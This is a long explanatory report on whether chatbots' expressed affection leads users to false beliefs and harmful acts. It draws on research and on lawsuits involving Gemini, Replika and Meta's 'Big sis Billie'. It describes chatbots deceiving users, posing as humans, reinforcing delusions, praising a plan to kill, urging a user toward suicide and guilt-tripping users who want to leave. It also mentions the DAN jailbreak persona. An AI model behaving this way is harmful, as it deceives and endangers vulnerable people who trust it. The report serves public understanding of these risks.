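# Whether a chatbot's affection can lead people to act on false beliefs or harmful requests

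## What a romantic appeal is and how a chatbot can make one

A romantic appeal is an attempt to get someone to believe or do something by expressing love for them or invoking the love they feel. The love may be real, as when a man begs his wife to see a doctor because he is afraid of losing her. A stranger on a dating site who feigns love to get money for a plane ticket is also making a romantic appeal. People have given away their savings, kept secrets and broken the law for someone they believed loved them.

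Chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in text or speech, can now produce the same kind of language. Some are companion chatbots, such as Replika or the personas on Character.AI, which a company sells or a user sets up to act as a friend or partner. Others, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are general-purpose assistants, but some users form relationships with them too. Whether chatbots can influence people like a human lover depends on exactly what the lover does, and one well-documented human example is a fraud.

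### How the appeal works between people

Romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, is fraud in which the criminal spends weeks winning a victim's trust or love before asking for money. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from Southeast Asian scam compounds, many of them trafficked workers, along with five victims. The researchers divide the scam into three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker.

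In the hook stage, operators make contact and, above all, select their targets. They send "wrong number" texts in bulk or write from bought social media profiles. In the first few conversations they find out the target's job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, then drop anyone who looks poor or unreceptive. The people they keep have money and are often lonely. The operators then move the conversation to an encrypted app, where the original platform can't monitor it. Because of this selection, victims of romance fraud are far from a random sample of the people fraudsters contact, which matters for any estimate of how well the method works.

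Line is the long middle stage, in which the operator becomes part of the victim's daily life. One survivor of a compound in Myanmar had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The bosses chose that trade because most men would not ask about the details, and because a woman with her own income would not seem to be after their money. Operators write often, mirror the victim's interests and gradually bring up their own investments, as a kind of mentoring. By the end of this stage, the victim habitually confides in the operator and has a reason to take their word about money. Most of the labour goes into Hook and Line. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on these two stages.

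In the extraction stage, called "sinker," the worker hands the victim to a senior operator, who introduces a fake trading platform, shows early gains and often allows a small real withdrawal. The operator then urges the victim to deposit more and, when the victim tries to cash out, invents fees and freezes the account. Affection plays a surprisingly small part at this stage. It made the victim willing to listen to investment advice from someone they trust, but much of the persuasion now comes from the fake platform, which makes the investment look good and seems to prove the advice right.

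### Four steps from affection to harm

Romance-baiting fraud follows a sequence that can also occur where nobody planned it: attachment, false belief, suggestion or request, and act. Attachment means a lasting emotional bond, in which a person keeps seeking the other out and is distressed at losing them. In the fraud, the victim grows fond of the operator, comes to believe that the platform is genuine, is told that now is the time to deposit money, and deposits it.

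Evidence that people reach one of these steps doesn't show that they reach the next, because some drop out at each step. As a made-up example, suppose that of 1,000 people attached to a chatbot, one in ten came to hold a false belief through it, one in ten of those received a suggestion to act on the belief, and one in ten of those did, which leaves one person who acted. A survey of attachment would only count the original 1,000. An experiment that shifts opinions by several points on a scale measures belief, but it doesn't show whether anyone would spend ten dollars because of that belief.

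It is also unsafe to infer from a person's action that love for a chatbot caused it. A man who acts on a delusion that he discussed with a chatbot he loved may have had the delusion first, or might have acted without the love. People can also comply with a request without believing anything false, for example by agreeing to hide a relationship from a spouse.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

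*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "persuasion" to mean any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. It sorts kinds of influence by how they affect the person's reasoning.

A woman's partner might want her to put her savings into his business. If he shows her the accounts and she finds them sound, he has persuaded her rationally, because she had the evidence and could have refused. If he tells her that a woman who loved him would not need to see the accounts, he is manipulating her, which means influencing her decision by bypassing or weakening her ability to reason. If he forges the accounts, he is deceiving her, which is manipulation that works by causing a false belief. If he threatens to publish her private photographs unless she pays, he is coercing her. Akbulut and colleagues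 distinguish coercion from manipulation because coercion forcibly narrows a person's options and need not change their mind about anything.

Emotional framing means wording a claim or request in terms of love, guilt, fear or loss. It is not manipulative in itself. The husband's fear is real and relevant to whether his wife should see a doctor, while the partner's line about love is irrelevant to whether his business is sound.

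Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two harms of manipulation. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it disregards the person's right to deliberate. It causes outcome harm only if it works and the change goes against the person's interests. A woman who sees through the line about love and keeps her savings has suffered only process harm. She could also lose her money without being manipulated, if an honest partner with accurate accounts went bankrupt. The distinction matters legally because the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

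Akbulut and colleagues include the word "deliberately" in their definition of manipulation, which seems to require a mind with purposes. Whether a language model has purposes is disputed, but their measurements don't depend on the answer. They gave a model a covert goal, with or without instructions to use particular manipulative cues, and counted the cues in what it wrote. To measure effects, they compared the beliefs and choices of people who had talked to the model with those of people who had only read information cards. A message like "If you log off now I'll be alone all night" can make a reader feel guilty whether or not the chatbot can feel lonely.

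For chatbots, it makes sense to drop the requirement of intent and define manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. The definition of deception needs the same change, because a chatbot that claims to be a nurse in Leeds can create a false belief without intending to. Without intent, calling something manipulation no longer implies that someone is to blame. Whether the blame belongs to the company that trained the model, whoever wrote its instructions, or no one becomes a separate question. The definition could also cover any text that happens to confuse a reader, which is a good reason to count specific cues rather than general impressions.

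### Where a chatbot's affection comes from

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text in a large body of human writing. That writing includes novels, dialogues and exchanges in which people comfort one another, so the model can produce the words people use when they care. Gressel and colleagues describe these as statistical patterns associated with empathy, rapport and trustworthiness, with no genuine emotion behind them. In the next stage, called preference training, raters compare alternative replies and the developer tunes the model towards the ones they prefer. Raters tend to prefer attentive, kind replies and, less desirably, replies that agree with the user.

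A developer or operator can then give the chatbot a persona through the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. The prompt can supply a name, a biography and a manner, and the model will stay in character. Users also shape the persona. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots for emotional or social purposes and found that 19% had named their chatbot, 16% had chosen its personality traits and 28% had told it how to treat them.

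Memory gives a user and a chatbot a shared history. A model can draw on earlier details as long as they fit in its context window, the text it can process at one time, and some products also carry notes from one conversation to the next. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romances with AI, recruited from a Chinese-language community. In their review of earlier research, they describe simulated memory as perhaps the most critical feature, because it lets a user sustain a story of commitment, even of marriage. They also point to constant availability and the absence of any risk of rejection. Voice makes the exchange more like a phone call, though text still dominates. Among Rainie and Husser's respondents, 12% talked to chatbots mostly by voice, and another 20% used voice and text about equally.

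None of this requires the user to be fooled. In the 1960s, people credited ELIZA, a very simple conversational script, with understanding them, which horrified its inventor. Media researchers have long used the term "parasocial" for the one-sided bond that viewers form with a television presenter or a fictional character, but a chatbot, unlike a presenter, answers the user. The bond can also form quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people chat with a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, the participants' view of it was growing closer to their view of their own AI companions. But they were all experienced users who already had a companion to compare it with, and newcomers might well respond more slowly.

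### Three situations

A criminal can run a chatbot that poses as a human in order to get a victim's money. The victim is already wrong about who is writing before any investment comes up. Gressel and colleagues report that scam compounds already use language models. In a small week-long trial, they also found that people trusted a model posing as a person more than they trusted human operators.

With a companion chatbot the user knows that it is a machine. There is no planned theft, but there is a company whose product is the affection itself. Replika had more than ten million registered users by 2023, and about 40% of them described their chatbot as a romantic partner or spouse, according to figures that Pang and colleagues cite. (Registered users are not the same as active ones, so the number of lasting romances is presumably a good deal smaller.)

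A general-purpose assistant can also enter a romantic exchange that no company designed. A user may start by discussing a work problem or a bereavement, and weeks later one side writes something affectionate. Because the model's next reply depends on the conversation so far, affectionate messages tend to lead to more of them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, and found declarations of romantic interest far more often in the longer ones. This could be because romance prolongs conversations or because long conversations lead to romance.

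These situations can overlap. In early 2024, a Chinese social media creator known as Lisa drew millions of views with posts about her relationship with DAN, a persona that users create by prompting ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions. ChatGPT was a general assistant, but it took on the role of a lover because users asked it to.

Findings from one situation often don't apply well to another. How much people trust a chatbot they believe is human is a poor guide to how much they would trust one they know is a machine. A fraud victim who learns that the lover was a program also loses the basis of the bond, whereas a Replika user already knows they are talking to a program.

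### How many people use chatbots this way

Estimates for American adults range from 4% to 28%, mostly because researchers asked different questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which breaks down the same survey, reports that 4% of adults use them for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, the shares are 7% and 20%, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

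Rainie and Husser surveyed internet-using adults with the polling firm YouGov in May 2026 and classed 27% as companion users. This is higher than Pew's figure because their definition, given in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's illustrated report *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), includes people who use chatbots to amuse themselves. Among companion users, one in five had turned to a chatbot for company when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. That is about 5% and 2.4% of all internet-using adults, which is close to Pew's findings. Most companion users also don't see AI as a companion: 45% called it just a tool, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante.

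Rates among young people are higher but less certain. Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Soulmates*, found that 15% of Americans aged 18 to 30 who already had a human partner often chatted with an AI romantic companion. They drew their 2,431 respondents from online panels by quota, not at random, and published with an institute whose mission is to strengthen marriage. They also cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of 18- to 28-year-olds had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. The 28% is a counselling firm's figure for the share of adults with at least one "intimate or romantic" relationship with AI, which Shibu (2026) repeats in *Anthropic President Says This Is ‘a Terrible Use of AI.’* It is so much higher than the other figures that it probably reflects a very loose reading of "intimate" or an unusual sample.

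People mostly use general assistants for this, rather than products sold for romance. ChatGPT was the most common platform among Willoughby and colleagues' respondents. In Rainie and Husser's wider group, 54% used ChatGPT more than any other chatbot, and 1% used Character.AI most. Counting users somewhat understates how much people use companion products, since Character.AI's users reportedly spend more than an hour a day on it.

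## Three views of what a chatbot's affection can do

An hour a day with an affectionate chatbot could change what a person believes and does, but researchers disagree about how much the affection matters. Some think affection itself gives the chatbot influence, because people trust those they love and make sacrifices for them. Researchers who study political persuasion have found that chatbots change minds mainly by supplying information, which suggests that affection has little effect. Some psychiatrists think the chatbot amplifies a problem the user already had, and that the user's love for the chatbot and the delusion may both be symptoms of it.

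If affection is the main cause of the harm, a rule against chatbots professing love would remove much of the danger. But it would do little about a chatbot that misleads people with a flood of false claims, and it might not help a user whose psychosis had already begun.

### Affection as a means of influence

The argument starts from ordinary relationships, in which people believe those they love without checking, confide in them, and give up time and money for them. To some degree, people respond the same way to a chatbot that behaves like a partner, even when they know it is a chatbot. A chatbot can also keep up this behaviour for as long as the user wants. If this is right, an attached user will do things at a chatbot's suggestion that they would not do at the suggestion of a stranger or a search engine.

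*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the danger to a sense of obligation. People follow mostly unstated rules about what they owe friends and family. A chatbot can trigger those rules by remembering a user's birthday, keeping a stable personality and adapting to them. Whoever controls the chatbot can then exploit the user's feeling that they owe it something. Leibo and colleagues call this the "companionship attack vector". They contrast it with frauds that imitate a bank or a government office, which rely on impersonal trust and need to convince the victim only for a moment. They also think lonely people are especially exposed, because the promise of company attracts them and their loneliness makes them easier to manipulate.

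People may still feel this obligation when they know the chatbot is a program. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who knew it was a machine but worried about what would become of it if they could no longer talk to it. The user had not spoken to it for a day because they couldn't face it with that question unresolved. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research on people's tendency to treat machines as though they had human minds, describes a study of posts on a Replika forum in which some users put the chatbot's supposed needs ahead of their own. People who write about their mental health on such a forum aren't typical users, so the study shows that this happens but not how often.

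Knox and colleagues also explain why an unlimited supply of affection might matter. Faking warmth drains people, and the strain tends to narrow the gap between what they show and what they feel. A chatbot can produce warm messages indefinitely without that strain. Human relationships also end, through death, distance or a quarrel, while a companion chatbot has no natural endpoint and its maker has a commercial reason not to add one. The scam compounds employed most of their workers to win and hold victims' trust, and software can do that work cheaply.

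Sometimes the affectionate message is itself the request. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a married reporter that he didn't love his spouse and was in love with the chatbot. A Replika user reported that their companion had said several times it would prefer them not to date anyone else. Knox and colleagues call this trait high attachment anxiety and suspect it could isolate users from other people. They define a harm as something that leaves people worse off than they would be without the chatbot, or with a more responsibly designed one. But they drew their list of traits from science fiction as well as real incidents, and they present the causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

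Moore and colleagues go further and recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop expressing romantic or platonic interest in users and stop misrepresenting themselves as sentient. They concluded from participants' chat logs that belief in a conscious, loving chatbot came before other delusions, such as the belief that user and chatbot were making fantastical scientific discoveries together. They answer the possible objection that the rule would also block harmless fiction by pointing to a participant who began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. They acknowledge that their data show only correlations, which is weak support for a ban that covers friendly as well as romantic interest.

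Some plaintiffs' lawyers make this argument in court. In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide, and publicly accused ChatGPT of emotional manipulation. A complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission accuses Replika of "love bombing", or overwhelming new users with declarations of love and need. A lawsuit over a defective product also depends on the claim that the company could have built the chatbot differently. Freire and colleagues give some support for that claim by citing an audit of companion apps. The audit found guilt-inducing replies to users who said goodbye, but one of the apps had none, so companies can evidently do without them.

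Affection could give a chatbot influence in two ways. Users might be more likely to believe each message because they love the chatbot, or they might keep talking for longer and so read more messages. Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages are associated with longer conversations, but this doesn't show that anyone believed a chatbot because they loved it.

### Information as the means of persuasion

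Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders, including champion debaters, in typed conversations about public policy. The chatbots were more persuasive, and the researchers argue that this was because they made more factual claims. Among both humans and chatbots, the persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and chatbots can write far more claims in a few minutes than a person can. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and message length, it did no better than the best humans.

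Warmth seems to have contributed much less. The restricted chatbot's ratings fell more for the quality of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned than for how understood they felt. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

Applying Hackenburg and colleagues' account to companion chatbots is an extrapolation, because they were not writing about love. If the account does hold for companion chatbots, one that lacked arguments could not make up for that with endearments. Romance-baiting fits this quite well, since by the last stage of the fraud the victim is looking at a trading platform full of apparent evidence.

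Emotional cues might even reduce a chatbot's influence. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were slightly less likely to. One possible explanation is that people don't go to a machine that seems sensitive for a correct answer. But the study didn't establish that these impressions affected whether people took the advice, and taking a chatbot's advice is different from doing it a favour.

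This doesn't make chatbots safe, because "information" here means claims that someone could check, and many of those claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones and that people were bad at telling them apart. They don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would bypass their reasoning about as effectively as flattery does.

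The account has important limits when applied to love. The participants talked to strangers and weren't told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between friends can be unusually effective, and that chatbots may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already trusts. The participants also had little at stake, unlike someone choosing between a chatbot and a spouse.

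They also point out that how often people encounter a message can matter more than how persuasive it is each time. Affection could then be important even if people are persuaded only by information. Someone who talks to a companion every evening hears many more of its claims than someone who argues with a chatbot once in a paid survey.

### The chatbot as an amplifier

Delusions have long incorporated the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. Doctors did not conclude that radio had made those patients ill. Some researchers suspect that a person on the way to psychosis would likewise have become deluded without a chatbot, which only supplied the theme.

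Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) set out this position in *The Dynamics of Delusion* to test it. They grant that a reply that encourages a delusion may look damning in a chat log without having made the person worse. Showing that it did would require comparing its effect with that of a different reply, and the obvious alternative, contradicting the delusion, often fails. Heavy chatbot use may also result from illness. The clinical article *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes it as equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then makes their condition worse.

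Psychiatrists recognise erotomanic delusions, in which a patient is convinced that another person loves them. Such a patient might believe this of a chatbot as easily as of a celebrity. An important difference is that the chatbot might tell the patient it does love them.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* attributes a patient's psychosis to a substance, while a chatbot agreed with the delusions. Removing the chatbot would not have removed the original cause, but it might have changed how firmly or how long the patient held the beliefs.

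Most psychiatric writing takes this more moderate view, that the chatbot contributes but isn't the sole cause. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, call chatbots "contextual modifiers" that may shape how a psychosis begins or what form it takes. Keshavan and colleagues take a similar view in a 2026 paper, as summarised in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of cases and commentary. They worry that a chatbot may reinforce the existing beliefs of people with serious mental illness or at risk of psychosis, and impair their ability to test those beliefs against reality.

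*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* applies the diathesis-stress model to the problem. In this model, illness results from an underlying vulnerability (the diathesis) combined with stress. Chatbots are available all night, so heavy use can reduce people's sleep, and it can also isolate them. Both effects raise the risk of psychosis in a vulnerable person. On this account, a chatbot could do harm without saying anything false or affectionate.

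The evidence for this is still limited. Six of the seven articles on "AI psychosis" in the scoping review were conceptual, and the seventh used simulated users. Hudon and Stip say they make no causal claim. *Characterizing the spiral*, another paper on how existing vulnerabilities may interact with chatbots, acknowledges that little is known about the exact mechanisms.

A developer's defence in a lawsuit depends heavily on which version is true. If the user would have suffered the same harm without the chatbot, the company did not cause it. If the chatbot made an existing illness worse, the user's history is a much weaker defence, especially if the company knew that vulnerable people used its product.

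There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a user has to be vulnerable. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner, a user who revises each belief by exactly as much as the laws of probability require. This user could still spiral into a false belief when talking to a sycophantic chatbot, even one that could state only facts, because the chatbot could choose facts that confirmed what the user already suspected. In a made-up example, a woman who suspects that her neighbour is watching her hears about every night his light was on and none of the nights it was off. The model shows that a spiral doesn't require a disordered mind, but it can't be used to estimate how many real spirals happen without one.

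### Dependence as a multiplier

Freire and colleagues suggest an intermediate view, that emotional dependence "may magnify the consequences of unsafe responses" because advice from a trusted confidant may carry more emotional weight than the same advice from an impersonal tool. The bad advice itself can have another cause, such as an error by the model or its tendency to agree with the user.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells two people that they can stop taking their medication. One mostly uses it for recipes and asks a pharmacist first. The other has confided in it every night for a year and stops taking the pills. The second person's dependence on the chatbot helps explain why only they followed the advice, though it didn't cause the chatbot to give it. The same dependence might have done some good if the advice had been sound.

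Freire and colleagues offer this as the more defensible conclusion from limited evidence. They were considering a large collection of conversation excerpts that Replika users chose to share. The chatbot introduced harmful content in some excerpts and went along with what the user had said in others. The excerpts can't show how common such exchanges are, or whether anyone hurt themselves as a result.

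The idea applies best when the advice has nothing to do with the relationship. It applies less well when a chatbot asks a user not to date anyone else, because both the request and the user's reason to grant it come from the affection. It would also need revising if training a model to be affectionate made it agree with users more, since the same training would then increase both the dependence and the amount of bad advice. Freire and colleagues also accept that affection can be used more directly, and warn that a companion's apparent concern could be used to sell products, collect intimate information or promote an ideology.

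### Where the views part

To test whether attachment makes people comply more than the words alone would, researchers could have a chatbot recommend the same poor investment, in the same words, to people who had grown attached to it over several months and to people who had used it only for spreadsheets. More investment by the attached group would suggest that affection adds to the effect of the words. Equal investment would favour Hackenburg and colleagues' emphasis on information. If attachment made a difference only to people who were already isolated or unwell, the psychiatrists' account would fit best. The researchers would have to assign people to the two groups at random, because trusting people may be more likely both to become attached and to invest. They would also have to keep the amount of talk about the investment equal, so that a difference in exposure couldn't explain the result.

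*Does the chatbot or the user start the false belief?* Chat logs show who stated a belief first, but that may not be who started it, since a user may voice a wild idea only after a week of being told they are a genius. The ideal experiment would vary a chatbot's behaviour and see who became deluded, but Mehta and colleagues consider this unethical, so they study the order of messages instead. They test whether the chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones, after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. If they don't, the user would probably have expressed those beliefs anyway. If they do, the chatbot probably contributed, although worsening mania could be driving both sets of messages. For affection to be the starting point, declarations of love would have to come before the false beliefs and make them more likely. If the beliefs grew with the number of supporting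 claims the chatbot made, whether or not it was affectionate, those claims would be the better explanation.

*Do changes of belief lead to costly acts?* Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, and that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. If people gave up large sums or left their partners after purely factual conversations, affection would be unnecessary for such acts. If facts changed opinions but costly acts happened mostly among people who had bonded with the chatbot, affection would matter most at the last of the four steps. The psychiatrists' account would gain support if similar patients who had never used a chatbot did the same things at the same rate.

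There are two figures on the scale of the problem, but neither is a rate of harm caused by chatbots. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That estimate comes from an automated analysis that has not been peer reviewed, according to the case report on substance-induced psychosis. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases. OpenAI's figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, and the support group knows only about those who came forward.

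A better estimate would compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use them. If psychosis were equally common in both groups and only the content of the delusions differed, chatbots would look more like radio, a source of material for delusions rather than a cause of psychosis. A higher rate among users, including those with no earlier signs of illness, would suggest that chatbots are a cause. Implicating affection in particular would require finding more harm among people attached to a chatbot than among people who spend just as many hours using one for work.

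## Cases in which attached users acted

A single case can show how one person went from attachment to action, often with the chatbot's own messages as evidence. But most of what the public knows about such cases comes from lawsuits. The complaint sets out the plaintiff's allegations, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote. If the defendant asks the court to dismiss the suit, the judge assumes for the sake of argument that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. A plaintiff can therefore win that ruling without proving anything about what happened.

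Families' accounts and chat logs have weaknesses too. A father may not know what his son was thinking, and a log doesn't show what else was going on in the user's life. Of the cases here, only Jaswant Singh Chail's ended with a judge's findings, and the judge was deciding how to sentence him, not whether a chatbot was to blame.

### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. He began using Gemini, Google's general assistant, in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel plans, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*. His family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, that Gavalas was also going through a divorce and went to the chatbot for comfort.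 He died by suicide on 2 October. In March 2026 his father, Joel, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California.

Joel found the conversations on his son's computer about two weeks after the death. They filled some 2,000 printed pages. To Vima's *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, draws on chat transcripts as well as the complaint, so readers can check a few of the family's allegations against the conversations.

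Gavalas's early exchanges with Gemini were ordinary. He wrote that he was upset about his marriage, Gemini replied sympathetically, and they discussed whether an AI could be sentient. Then he turned on Gemini Live, which let him talk to the chatbot aloud, and told the chatbot it was creepy and "way too real". He also upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that could respond to the emotion in his voice. Over the following weeks the conversations grew longer. Gemini called him its husband and "my king", and said their love was built for eternity.

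Accounts differ on who started the romance. Gavalas named the chatbot Xia, according to To Vima. His family alleges that after he switched to voice, Gemini began talking as though it were deflecting asteroids from the Earth and took on a persona he had "never requested or initiated", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since he could have named the chatbot without asking it to be his wife. The order of the messages would show who first wrote romantically, but the passages journalists have quoted don't make this clear.

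Gavalas's beliefs went well beyond thinking that Gemini loved him. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* quotes the complaint, which alleges that Gemini told him it was a fully sentient "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) held in digital captivity, and that he had been chosen to free it. It also allegedly warned him that federal agents were watching him and suggested that his father was a government informant. When he sent a photograph of a nearby car's licence plate, Gemini allegedly replied that it was running the number, then told him that the car belonged to the people following him.

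Gemini had presumably looked nothing up, but its reply helped persuade Gavalas by giving him what seemed to be independent evidence for the story, in addition to a lover's word. A fake trading platform does much the same for a victim of romance-baiting. Edelson makes a similar point about the addresses Gemini supplied. They were real, so when Gavalas went to one he found a building there, which added to his belief.

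#### The missions

By late September, Gemini was giving him assignments. It told him that they could be together only if it had a body, and that a truck would bring a humanoid robot to a storage facility near Miami International Airport. According to the complaint, it instructed him to intercept the truck and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no records or witnesses. On 29 September he drove more than 90 minutes to the site with knives and tactical gear, but no truck came.

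It seems likely that Gavalas did make this trip. He told the chatbot in the transcripts that he had gone there armed, though neither the complaint's quotations nor the press reports mention a witness. His father confirmed that he had also just quit his job without warning, and found this badly out of character.

Two days later Gemini sent him back to the same facility for a medical mannequin and gave him a code for the door. When the code failed, Gemini told him the mission had been compromised and he should withdraw. The failure could have been good evidence that the story was invented, but Gemini's explanation presented it as further proof that someone was working against them.

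At one point Gavalas asked Gemini whether they were in a role-playing game so realistic that the player couldn't tell it was a game. Gemini falsely answered that they were not, and called his question a "classic dissociation response", meaning a symptom of psychological detachment from reality. This is probably the clearest example of manipulation in the case, because Gemini treated the doubt that might have freed him from his false beliefs as a sign of illness.

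In the transcripts, Gemini also reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in fictional role play, and at times it tried to end the conversation, but the story resumed each time. These reminders are hard to reconcile with the allegation by the family's lawyers that Google designed Gemini "to never break character". But other messages flatly contradicted the reminders, which made them much less useful to him.

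#### The last request

After the missions failed, Gemini told Gavalas that since it could not get a body, he would have to leave his own and join it in digital form. It set a countdown. He said repeatedly that he was afraid, and worried about what his death would do to his family. Gemini acknowledged that his family would find the explanation cruel, but suggested that he leave them notes and videos. A couple of times in the final conversation it also told him to seek help and directed him to a suicide hotline. (In the United States, people can reach one by calling or texting 988.)

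This case has all four steps, and the chatbot supplied both the false belief and the request. The last request was also a romantic appeal in the strict sense, because Gemini said that it would allow the two of them to be together. Unlike in a scam, where a fraudster wants money, no human wanted the robot, the mannequin or his death, and the sequence that scam compounds plan in stages seems to have developed without a plan.

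It is less certain how far love caused the acts. He had no documented history of mental illness, and his father knew of none. Heise's *Delusional relationship with AI chatbot* notes that even the complaint describes him developing signs of psychosis during the two months. A first episode of psychosis would not have left an earlier record, so the lack of one doesn't show that he was well when he started. Someone becoming psychotic might have been unusually ready to accept both the romance and the conspiracy.

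#### Google's reply and the state of the case

Google offered its sympathies to the family and said it was reviewing the claims. It said Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". It added that AI models "are not perfect". According to Angelo (2026), in *Google’s AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love*, the company also linked to an evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm. Gavalas had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that result is about a later model.

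The family alleges that no self-harm detection was triggered and that no human intervened, but Edelson told O'Brien it was unclear whether anything had been flagged to Google's human reviewers. Gemini could have recommended a hotline without an alert reaching an employee. Google's internal records should show whether any alert did, and the family's lawyers could demand those records if the suit goes ahead.

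The suit is mainly a product liability claim. The family argues that Gemini was defective because it could build delusions around real places and people, and because features meant to hold users' attention also made them dependent. They also accuse Google of negligence and of failing to warn users about those risks. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, as of April 2026 Google had not filed an answer or a motion, and the court had set the first case-management conference for 2 June. No judge had yet ruled on the allegations.

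### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, to making threats to kill and to possessing an offensive weapon. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, under an order that kept him in a psychiatric hospital until he was well enough for prison.

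Earlier that December, Chail had created a Replika companion, which he named Sarai. They exchanged thousands of messages, many of them sexual. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It called his plan to kill the Queen wise and encouraged him when he asked whether he could carry it out. He believed that he and Sarai would be united after his death.

Chail was strongly attached to the chatbot and his act was extremely serious, but he suggested it himself. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. He had already tried to get near the royal family by applying for jobs in the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police. In his sentencing remarks, the judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic, but found that his homicidal thoughts came before the psychosis.

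Sarai's approval may still have mattered. A human girlfriend might have been horrified by the plan or called the police, whereas Chail got praise from a chatbot he loved. But Replika's maker was not on trial, so the court did not have to decide whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot. The case is good evidence that a companion chatbot can endorse a plan to kill someone, but much weaker evidence that affection can lead someone to form such a plan.

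### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired man from New Jersey with a cognitive impairment, began a seemingly romantic conversation on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot made by Meta. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman and invited him to visit, giving an address, according to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*. He set out to meet "Billie", fell on the way, and died of his injuries three days later, in March 2025.

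Reuters made the case public that August, using messages Wongbandue's family had shared. He seems to have started the conversation by accident, by sending only the letter T, and his daughter said the replies were flirtatious from then on. Meta declined to comment on his death.

He believed that a woman named Billie existed and wanted to see him, a simpler false belief than the one Gavalas came to hold. The chatbot had repeatedly assured him it was true, and anyone who believed it would have had an ordinary reason to travel. The trip was not dangerous in itself, and a healthier man might have made it and come home embarrassed. The deception led him to make a journey that proved fatal because he was frail.

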